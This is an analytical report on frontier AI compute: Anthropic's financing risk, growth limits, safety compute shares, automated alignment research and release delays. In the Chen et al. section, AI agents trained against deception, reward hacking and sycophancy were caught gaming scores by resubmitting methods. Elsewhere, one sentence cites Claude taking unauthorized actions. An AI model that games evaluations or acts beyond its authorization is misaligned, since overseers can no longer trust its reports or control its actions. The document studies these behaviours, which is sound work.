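### Whether customers will cover the bills

Kahn reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion it must pay within a year of September. It has started offering lower prices to customers who commit to minimum spending for several years, which would pass some of the risk to them.

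Anthropic's available funds and expected costs give a rough estimate of how much revenue it needs. At the end of September it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. If it pays its commitments at the average rates above, it will spend $71 billion on them in the first year and then $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If its other cash costs also stay at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year, its total costs will be about $94 billion in the first year and $140 billion a year after that.

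| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Cash gained or lost in first year | Cash gained or lost per year after that | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter rate) | −$60 billion | −$106 billion | Mid-2028 |
| $68 billion (third-quarter rate) | −$26 billion | −$72 billion | Mid-2029 |
| $136 billion (twice the third-quarter rate) | +$42 billion | −$4 billion | Not before 2031 |

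So Anthropic needs to roughly double its revenue and keep it there. That looks achievable, since revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters and two more quarters of similar growth would be enough. The calculation leaves out money that would help, from the November share sale and any savings from ending the SpaceX leases, but it also leaves out the additional TPUs, which could cost another $31–38 billion a year from 2028 to 2031. Larger research teams and price cuts would also raise the revenue Anthropic needs. The payments would mostly continue even if Anthropic chose to pause its own development.

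Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. This is strong evidence of demand in 2026 but much weaker evidence of demand in 2029, because businesses that increased their spending so quickly could also move it quickly if a competitor offered an equally good model for less. Anthropic itself expects growth to slow.

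At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the company still followed this rule in November 2026, it must have thought it had about a 90% chance of meeting its commitments. Outsiders cannot check the forecast to see whether it was right. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Rao's statement in May that Anthropic aims towards the top of its range of scenarios. Perhaps Anthropic uses the lower forecast for commitments it cannot escape and meets additional demand with short-term compute.

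### Easy credit and the Bank of England's warning

Epoch AI concluded from the TPU and data-centre loans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its evidence is fairly good for 2026. Investors arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and lending to Anthropic is easier now. Chips, memory and electricity are more likely to delay the next data centre.

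The evidence is weaker for the years after that. Of the nearly $50 billion in debt, only the $4.5 billion B class, about 9%, had no support from Broadcom or Google, so investors were relying heavily on two established companies as well as on Anthropic. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW in a similar way by the end of 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. If Broadcom promised $29 billion for each gigawatt, its backstops would total about $580 billion, less whatever the labs had already repaid. Other companies would probably have to share that risk, or lenders would have to accept more debt without a backstop. Epoch AI expects lenders to become more comfortable as the first deals perform well, but a few years of payments during a boom would be weak evidence of how the deals would perform in a downturn.

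The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) warned that a fall in asset prices could cause losses on lending to AI companies. It expected outside investors to finance about half of the spending it examined, mostly through debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's latest estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

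The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report*, published on November 26, 2026. The Bank put hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). That total includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and it counts SpaceX among the companies. It is not a forecast of losses, since most of these companies have large profits and most of the obligations will probably never cause a loss.

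Anthropic's financing fits the Bank's description well. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy $26.0 billion of its shares when it went public. That is more than a third of what Anthropic must pay for compute and other commitments in the year after September. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon could lose a large customer and money on its investment at the same time.

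There is also good evidence that the financing is opaque. Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts, and found only four that both sides named in their filings. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes on the same day differed by $15.7 billion. Some difference is normal because the two companies measure the notes from opposite sides, but this one is large. Anthropic also blacked out the price of its leased chips and the revenue targets that Google can use to defer its financing.

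If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic might miss Google's revenue targets and lose access to some of Google's funding. It could then pay Broadcom in notes, leaving Broadcom with less cash. If Anthropic later defaulted, Broadcom would owe money on its backstop and Google might have to cover rent for the data centres. Smaller suppliers would lose a customer they could not replace, and their lenders would lose money too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could probably absorb their own losses, but other investors might then refuse to lend even to sound AI projects.

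This risk is compatible with Epoch AI's view that money is available. The more easily labs and their suppliers can borrow, the more lenders stand to lose if revenue is lower than expected.

### How long two labs can outgrow the world

Even with unlimited credit, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot increase their compute faster than the world total indefinitely. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the two companies had about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025.

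Suppose the two labs together start with 20% and these growth rates continue. Their share after t years is:

20% × (4/3)^t

| Years | Two labs' compute | Everyone else's compute | World total | Two labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 220 | 300 | 27% |
| 2 | 320 | 580 | 900 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 2,700 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 8,100 | 63% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 24,300 | 84% |

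The labs would reach about 40% of the world's compute after two and a half years and a little over 80% after five. After 5.6 years they would need all of it, so their growth must slow before then unless the world total grows faster. Everyone else's growth would slow earlier, with their compute nearly tripling in the first year but growing by only 28% in the fifth.

The date depends heavily on the growth rates. If the labs grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would have more than ten years before their needs reached the world total. If they kept growing fourfold but the world total grew only 2.5-fold, they would have less than three and a half years. Epoch AI thought fourfold growth was likely to continue in 2026, citing outside forecasts that each lab would have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, its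 power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold in each of the previous two years. Better chips would make its compute grow faster than its power.

Cluster leases help a lab's compute grow faster than the world's total because they give the lab chips that someone else was going to use. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, its share of the world's compute rose and SpaceXAI's fell. Leasing gets harder as the two labs' share grows, because less compute is left to rent and the remaining owners value it more.

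Once the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world total, fourfold annual growth would require the amount of new compute installed each year to quadruple too. Epoch AI notes that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to rise by a factor of about 3.1 each year (4 / 1.3), from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's annual output, so spending in 2029 would be roughly 8 or 9% of output at its current size. Chip factories and power stations would have to grow at a similar pace.

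Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this quickly only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the labs' compute will grow more slowly. Progress would continue, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and researchers can still improve models with a fixed amount of compute. But Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to increase revenue fast enough to pay for the contracts they have already signed.

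## 2023 to 2026: how much compute goes to safety work

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. It set up a Superalignment team for this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike. OpenAI apparently did not keep this promise, and no frontier lab appears to have made a comparable numerical one since. Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026.

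### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, a fixed amount that would not grow with later purchases. It was using about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, so a fifth of what it had running in July was at most 40 megawatts, enough for some 27,500 H100s. (The amount would be larger if "secured" included chips on order.) Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023). That was true in 2023, but the same 40 megawatts would have been only about 2% of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025.

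The team does not seem to have received even that. Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never provided the promised compute. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI could answer that it had promised the compute to the alignment problem, not to one team, since it said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. Nobody outside the company could check this, because OpenAI had not published how much compute it had secured, how much alignment work used, or which projects counted toward the promise.

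### Who divides a lab's compute

A lab's leaders first have to divide compute between customers and R&D. Anthropic treats all its compute as "a single, fungible pool" shared by customers, researchers and other staff, according to a securities filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The economist Li Gan also calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, probably Anthropic's, that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share is larger than at OpenAI, which split its compute about equally between the two in 2025. It is surprising for a company that was turning away customers' requests, but it fits the policy Rao described of reserving a minimum amount of compute for model development.

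Google also has to divide its computing capacity between its own work and other companies that rent it through Google Cloud. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October 2026 that DeepMind's frontier research has priority, even though this can limit Google Cloud's sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

Developers then have to divide the research compute among projects, which can cause bitter disputes. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues,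 Wall Street Journal, 2026). *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) dates the announcement of his move to mid-June. The timing does not prove that he left because of compute, and researchers of his standing have plenty of other reasons to move.

The Journal also found that executives had to settle such disputes personally. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, retelling foreign press reports, wrote that Google's cofounder Sergey Brin sometimes moves compute to projects he considers important. If that is right, a project's share depends partly on who can get an executive's attention. Shazeer was a leader of Gemini, Google's main model, and still lost compute. A less famous safety researcher with no product would probably find it harder to win such a dispute.

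### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's estimate covers July 13–20, 2026. In the same week, R&D led by AI systems used about 12% of its R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In a period this short, a large training run starting or ending could change the percentages a good deal. Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work.

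Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the first SpaceX lease added about 516,000. If 73% of this total went to R&D and 6% of that R&D compute went to safety work, safety work had roughly 75,000 H100e, or 4.4% of the total. That is nearly three times the most OpenAI would have provided under its pledge from the chips it was running in 2023. The estimate would be somewhat lower if much of the 73% was employees' everyday use of Claude.

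Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish such figures regularly. The company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and monitor the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for independent auditors to check how every lab divides its compute, ideally with government support. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants labs to slow down. He argues that almost any agreement to slow down needs this check, because a lab could otherwise break the agreement on chips that nobody was monitoring.

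Some of Lifland's colleagues would go further and limit capability research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an illustrative example in which capability research falls from 64% of a lab's compute to 19%, safety and other non-capability research rises from 4% to 11%, and most of the rest goes to customers. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. ptd (2026) makes a more modest proposal in the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is Epoch AI's index of model capability, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is based on what nuclear plants spend on safety, and that analogy is a weak guide to what AI research needs.

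All of these proposals depend on distinguishing safety research from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capability work, since labs have a strong incentive to relabel capability projects as safety research. This rule would be harder to cheat, but it would also penalise labs for some useful safety research.

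### What different kinds of safety work need

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. One common method is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the model's internal calculations into recognisable features. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that building Gemma Scope, a set of these networks for its small open Gemma 2 models, took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter version. At 40% utilisation, that is roughly 46,000 H100-hours, or $125,000 at the October 2026 transaction price. For Llama 3 405B, 15% of the training compute would be about 4 million H100-hours, or $11 million. A frontier lab can easily afford that once, but less easily for every new model. The researchers also need enough chips to hold a full copy of the model while they study it.

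Testing for dangerous capabilities takes less compute. If a model attempts 1,000 tasks ten times each and uses a million tokens per attempt, the test takes 10 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. In March 2026, OpenAI's API was processing that many tokens every 40 seconds. Testers often also need further training runs to remove a model's refusals and find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Access to the model before release and time to study the results are often harder to get than chips.

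Filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content need compute for as long as a model is in service, and labs increasingly treat them as a condition for release. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in early 2025, added 23.7% to the compute needed for inference. A version from January 2026 added only about 1%. It screens every exchange with a check that uses very little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

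Monitoring a lab's own AI systems can also take a lot of compute. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. For every 100 chips doing the monitored work, OpenAI would need 20 more for monitoring, or a sixth of the combined total. If the 20% applied to half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, monitoring would need about 174,000 H100e, more than twice the estimate above for all of Anthropic's safety research.

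Safety training happens in the last stages of a model's development, when a lab trains the model to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests. A single attempt can take very little compute on a small model, but researchers usually need many attempts, and AI agents can now make them.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the best published account of what such work costs. In it, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The models they trained were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

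For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one H200. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could read each other's results before trying again.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

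closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. This mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so a method could not do well by fixing one test and neglecting the others.

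For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

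Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the winner of about 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck. The methods may also have reduced general ability more than the headline results imply. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five, and the check for lost ability could miss drops of that size. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

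The search for one failure cost less than $1,500, not counting the literature survey and the scoring. Each agent used about $4 of inference an hour, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours. Training 150 methods took about 75 GPU-hours, or $516 at the implied H200 rental rate for late November. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so eight hours on a single idea cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a lab's real work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the audit covered the same ten failures Sonnet 5 was working to fix, so the result does not mean that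 60 hours of work can replace most of Anthropic's safety training.

Harder problems would need far more chips. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on these. If each attempt took 64 GPUs for two days instead of one GPU for half an hour, 150 attempts would need about 460,000 GPU-hours and cost $3.2 million. At that price, a safety team would have to choose its experiments much more carefully.

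### Whether judgement is scarcer than chips

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them. Reading each of the 1,601 methods for 20 minutes would take a researcher 534 hours and cost $80,000 at $150 an hour. Training all of them cost about $5,500. More chips would widen this gap unless models could judge the results, which they don't yet do very well.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final dataset included only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time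 on these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Given its overall score, it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right, perhaps because it gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question. That fault may be fairly easy to correct. The researchers could also be wrong about which proposals are good, since nobody carried out the proposed research to check.

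A larger test of research ideas in general had similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with what researchers in four fields later published. The proposals matched the published topics but rarely the concrete approaches. Similarity to published work is an imperfect measure, since it counts against original ideas. But experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to those that resembled no human paper.

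*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes what could go wrong if a lab relied on such judgement. Many alignment research tasks have no clear test of success, and agents may make systematic errors on them that neither people nor other agents notice. The lab would then be confident that a dangerous model was safe. Extra compute would not help much, and could do harm by producing a lot of convincing but mistaken evidence.

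Chips limit some safety work much more than others. On problems with good tests, agents can turn compute into progress quite directly. On the rest, there aren't enough people who can tell whether the work is right. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated in March that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. If all of them, say 300 people, had worked at Anthropic, each would have had an average of about 250 H100e under the estimate above. That is not a severe shortage, though a team could still wait months for one large experiment.

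### Whether scarcity starves safety research

A common argument is that safety teams lose out in a compute shortage because products earn money and safety research does not. The Superalignment team's experience supports the claim that safety teams lose out, but not necessarily the explanation. ChatGPT had run short of capacity in early 2023, and OpenAI was still short of chips when the team failed to get its share of compute.

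The explanation is less convincing. If only about a quarter of a lab's compute goes to customers, safety research competes mainly with capability research. Suppose Anthropic wanted to double safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to 12%. Taking the extra compute from customers would cut their share by about 16%, while taking it from the rest of R&D would cut that share by about 6%. If the speed of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes, the second option would slow it by only about 3%, so a lab that wanted to make this change could do so even during a shortage.

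Gan's model compares taking compute for safety work from capability research with taking it from customers. It starts with a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and would reach AI better than top experts in 18 months. Taking compute from capability research delays that date and gives safety researchers more time. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when the research is finished. For this reason, customers are usually the better source in the model. Capability research becomes the better source when it takes more than about 64% of compute, as it may at the lab with the 73% figure.

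In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months' service. The starting risks are assumptions, so the results don't measure how dangerous AI is, but they show why timing matters. Knowledge that a lab gains early can reduce the danger from every later model.

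Some safety work is also well protected from commercial pressure. A lab that cannot release a model without filters will allocate chips to run them, because its revenue depends on them as much as on the model. The Superalignment team studied dangers that no current product poses, and that research lacks this protection.

The opposite argument, that scarcity helps safety because capability research needs more compute, has some merit. If every team's compute fell by half, capability research would slow by about 29% on Gan's assumption, while the small-model experiments of Chen and colleagues would barely be affected. But scarcity would hinder interpretability and testing on the largest models, and it would also hinder automated researchers if the price of inference rose.

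The labs' compute kept growing during the shortage of 2026. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million for the whole of 2023 to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of the increase reflects higher rents, but most of it bought more compute. Capability researchers may have had less compute than they wanted in 2026, but they almost certainly had more than ever before, so safety has yet to benefit from a slowdown.

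### When a smaller share is enough

A safety team's compute can grow even as its share of the lab's total shrinks. If its share halves while the total quadruples, its compute doubles (½ × 4 = 2). The table extends this example by another year, starting from a total of 100 units and a share of 10%. Fourfold is roughly how much Anthropic's spending grows each year.

| Year | Total compute | Safety share | Safety compute | All other compute |
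|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 380 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 2.5% | 40 | 1,560 |

After two years, safety researchers have four times as much compute as they started with, so they can run experiments that were impossible before. Everyone else's compute has grown more than 17-fold over the same period. Whether the safety team is better off depends on what it needs its compute for.

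The absolute amount of compute matters most for safety work whose size stays about the same. A fixed set of tests on a small model needs no more compute when the lab grows. Filters and monitoring, however, have to keep up with the number of requests or the amount of work that agents do. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the work it monitors, it needs a sixth of the combined total, so a 2.5% share would not be enough however large the lab becomes. Interpretability falls in between, because larger models take more compute to study but a lab does not have to study every copy.

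In Gan's model, by contrast, safety learning depends only on the share of compute, not the amount. That seems too strict for experiments like Chen's, but it is reasonable to worry that more compute will bring new and more dangerous models sooner, so that safety researchers have to learn faster to keep pace. A 25% rule would address this worry better than a promise like OpenAI's, which fixed the amount in 2023.

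### Researchers outside the labs

Universities and public institutes have far less compute, and the shortage affects them more directly. A group with a fixed grant of $100,000 could rent a Blackwell chip for about 36,000 hours at the spot price of early February 2026, but for only about 24,500 hours by early April. The group cannot raise its prices or sell shares to make up the difference, and it may not be able to sign the multi-year contracts that cloud companies increasingly want. QbitAI reported that some providers were asking start-ups to pay up to 30% in advance or find a guarantor.

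Public supercomputers fill some of the gap. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. Together they have less than half of the 75,000 H100e estimated above for Anthropic's safety work, and they also serve climate scientists, biologists and many others. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers access to government machines and to computing donated by companies.

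Many useful experiments fit within these limits. One of Chen and colleagues' methods needed half an hour on a single H200, about $3.44 at the late-November rental price, and the models are free to download. A university group could repeat much of that study and also do interpretability research on open models, although the largest need more than one server.

The larger obstacle is access to the labs' best models. Outsiders can pay to query these models, but whatever their budget, they usually cannot inspect the parameters, retrain the models or test them before release. Anthropic's plan to place independent evaluators inside the company would let a few outsiders use its models and chips, but they would still depend on Anthropic to give them enough of both.

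## 2025 to 2026: releases limited or delayed, and the part compute played

Between February 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models they had already trained. OpenAI blamed a shortage of chips, while Anthropic cited the danger of misuse. Anthropic also delayed training its next model so it could first improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows its developers' intentions and values. Limits caused by a shortage end when more chips arrive, but safety limits should last until the safeguards are good enough.

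### OpenAI runs out of GPUs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on February 27, 2025, but only to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month. Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to release it to $20-a-month subscribers too but was "out of GPUs", and that it would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week. The $20 subscribers began to get the model about a week after the release.

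OpenAI's prices fit this explanation. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times as much as for GPT-4o, its standard model. A very large model needs more chips for each token, and a high price discourages people from using it for work a smaller model could do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API in July, because the new and much cheaper GPT-4.1 did about as well on many tasks.

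Altman made a broader claim that August, a week after the release of GPT-5. According to The Verge, he told reporters that OpenAI had better models but could not offer them "because we don't have the capacity". This is harder to assess because he did not name a model or say when it might come out. OpenAI did have at least one stronger system, which had reached a gold-medal score on that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But its researchers had called it experimental and said that nothing with its mathematical ability would come out for several months, so it probably needed more work as well as more chips. Altman also told the reporters that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and a shortage would help justify that spending. Still, OpenAI's capacity was falling short of demand even though it was tripling each year, so the remark was probably at least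 partly true.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic gave access to about forty organisations that build or maintain important software, along with launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

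Some observers suspected that Anthropic also lacked the chips. Claude had frequent outages that spring, and the company had just tightened its usage limits. It could hardly have offered all its customers a model that cost five times as much per token as Opus.

Anthropic gave access to the model to organisations chosen for their role in software security, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. A compute shortage doesn't explain that choice. A lab that lacked only chips could have sold access to the highest bidders or given every customer a small allowance. Anthropic would also have had little reason to give away scarce compute if its main aim was to conserve it.

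Caution cost Anthropic less revenue during the shortage, because it would have struggled to serve the sales it gave up. The Mythos decision is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat a dangerous model if it had plenty of chips.

### Telling a capacity limit from a safety limit

Prices and quotas are a useful clue to why a lab limited a release. Both reduce demand, so a lab short of chips has good reason to use them. They do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal may need only a few thousand requests and can afford them. If a lab will not sell a model to the public at any price, it is probably worried about something other than capacity.

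Another clue is whether customers get access by spending more or by passing checks on who they are and what they plan to do. The two can be hard to separate, since a bank or large software company is both a big customer and easy to identify.

The timing of a wider release also helps show whether compute or safeguards delayed it, but labs add chips and improve safeguards almost continuously, so a release often follows both. Safeguards also need compute, so a lab could have a working filter but lack the chips to run it for everyone.

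Whether a lab's own staff can use the model is also a clue to why the lab limited its release. A lab with too few chips to serve millions of customers can usually find enough for some of its engineers, so if it restricts them too, it is probably worried about the model itself.

| Case | Price or quotas | Who got access | What preceded or must precede wider release | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
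| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 30 times GPT-4o's input price | $200 subscribers and developers | Tens of thousands of GPUs | Capacity |
| OpenAI's "better models", August 2025 | Not on sale | Nobody outside OpenAI | Unknown | Capacity, according to Altman |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Five times Opus's price, with free credits | Organisations chosen for their role in software | More chips and more work on safeguards | Security, with capacity a possible second reason |
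| Anthropic's release pause, autumn 2026 | None announced | No general release | Better misuse filters | Safety |

### What Anthropic held back in autumn 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive described four separate decisions, which news reports tended to conflate. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, but the six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train.

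| Decision | What Anthropic held back | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model, planned for November | January 2027 at the earliest |
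| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training |

The release pause appears to have been a safety decision rather than the result of a compute shortage. Anthropic tied it to a safeguard, and Amodei said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model, and it had far more compute than in April.

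The dates of the pause are less clear. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The pause must have ended before that date, started after it, or covered only other models.

The training delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give Anthropic time to better protect the model's weights (its parameters) and improve its alignment. Anthropic had earlier halted part of its training in response to an incident, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on September 1 in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

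Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic's motive for the delay was to wait for chips. Waiting does have an advantage, because Anthropic expected large deliveries from SpaceX and Amazon by the end of the year, so a run that starts in January can use a larger cluster than one that started in November. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It would not need to do that if it were only waiting for hardware.

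### Why six weeks may delay danger by only two or three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay's effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive was a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, said it was probably slightly too low.

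Both views can be right because they concern different dates. Amodei was talking about when Anthropic's next model will be ready. The forecasters were asking when AI will become dangerous, which may take several more generations of models and a lot of research. That research continues during the delay, because Anthropic's staff and existing models can still run experiments, improve training methods and prepare data. The January run will benefit from what they learn.

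What the researchers lose is six weeks of help from the next model. Suppose it would let them work faster by a fraction g. If it arrives 42 days late, the time they need to catch up afterwards is:

days lost = 42 × g / (1 + g)

| How much the next model speeds up research | Days lost |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2.4 |
| 25% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 100% | 21 |

This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows how a six-week delay can shrink to a few days. The loss would be larger if the next model were much better at research than the current one, and it could reach the full 42 days if every later training run also started six weeks late.

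Extra chips can also recover some of the time. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, it will have about 17% more after six weeks. A run that would take 90 days on its share of the November fleet would take about 77 days on the same share of the January fleet, so Anthropic would recover 13 of the 42 days. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei said that continuing smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

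### The 14-day wait

The waiting period could have a larger effect even though it is shorter, because it applies to every new frontier model. Each model starts helping with research two weeks late, so its successor arrives a little later, and the delays build up.

Lifland estimated the effect on two milestones: AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect on superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

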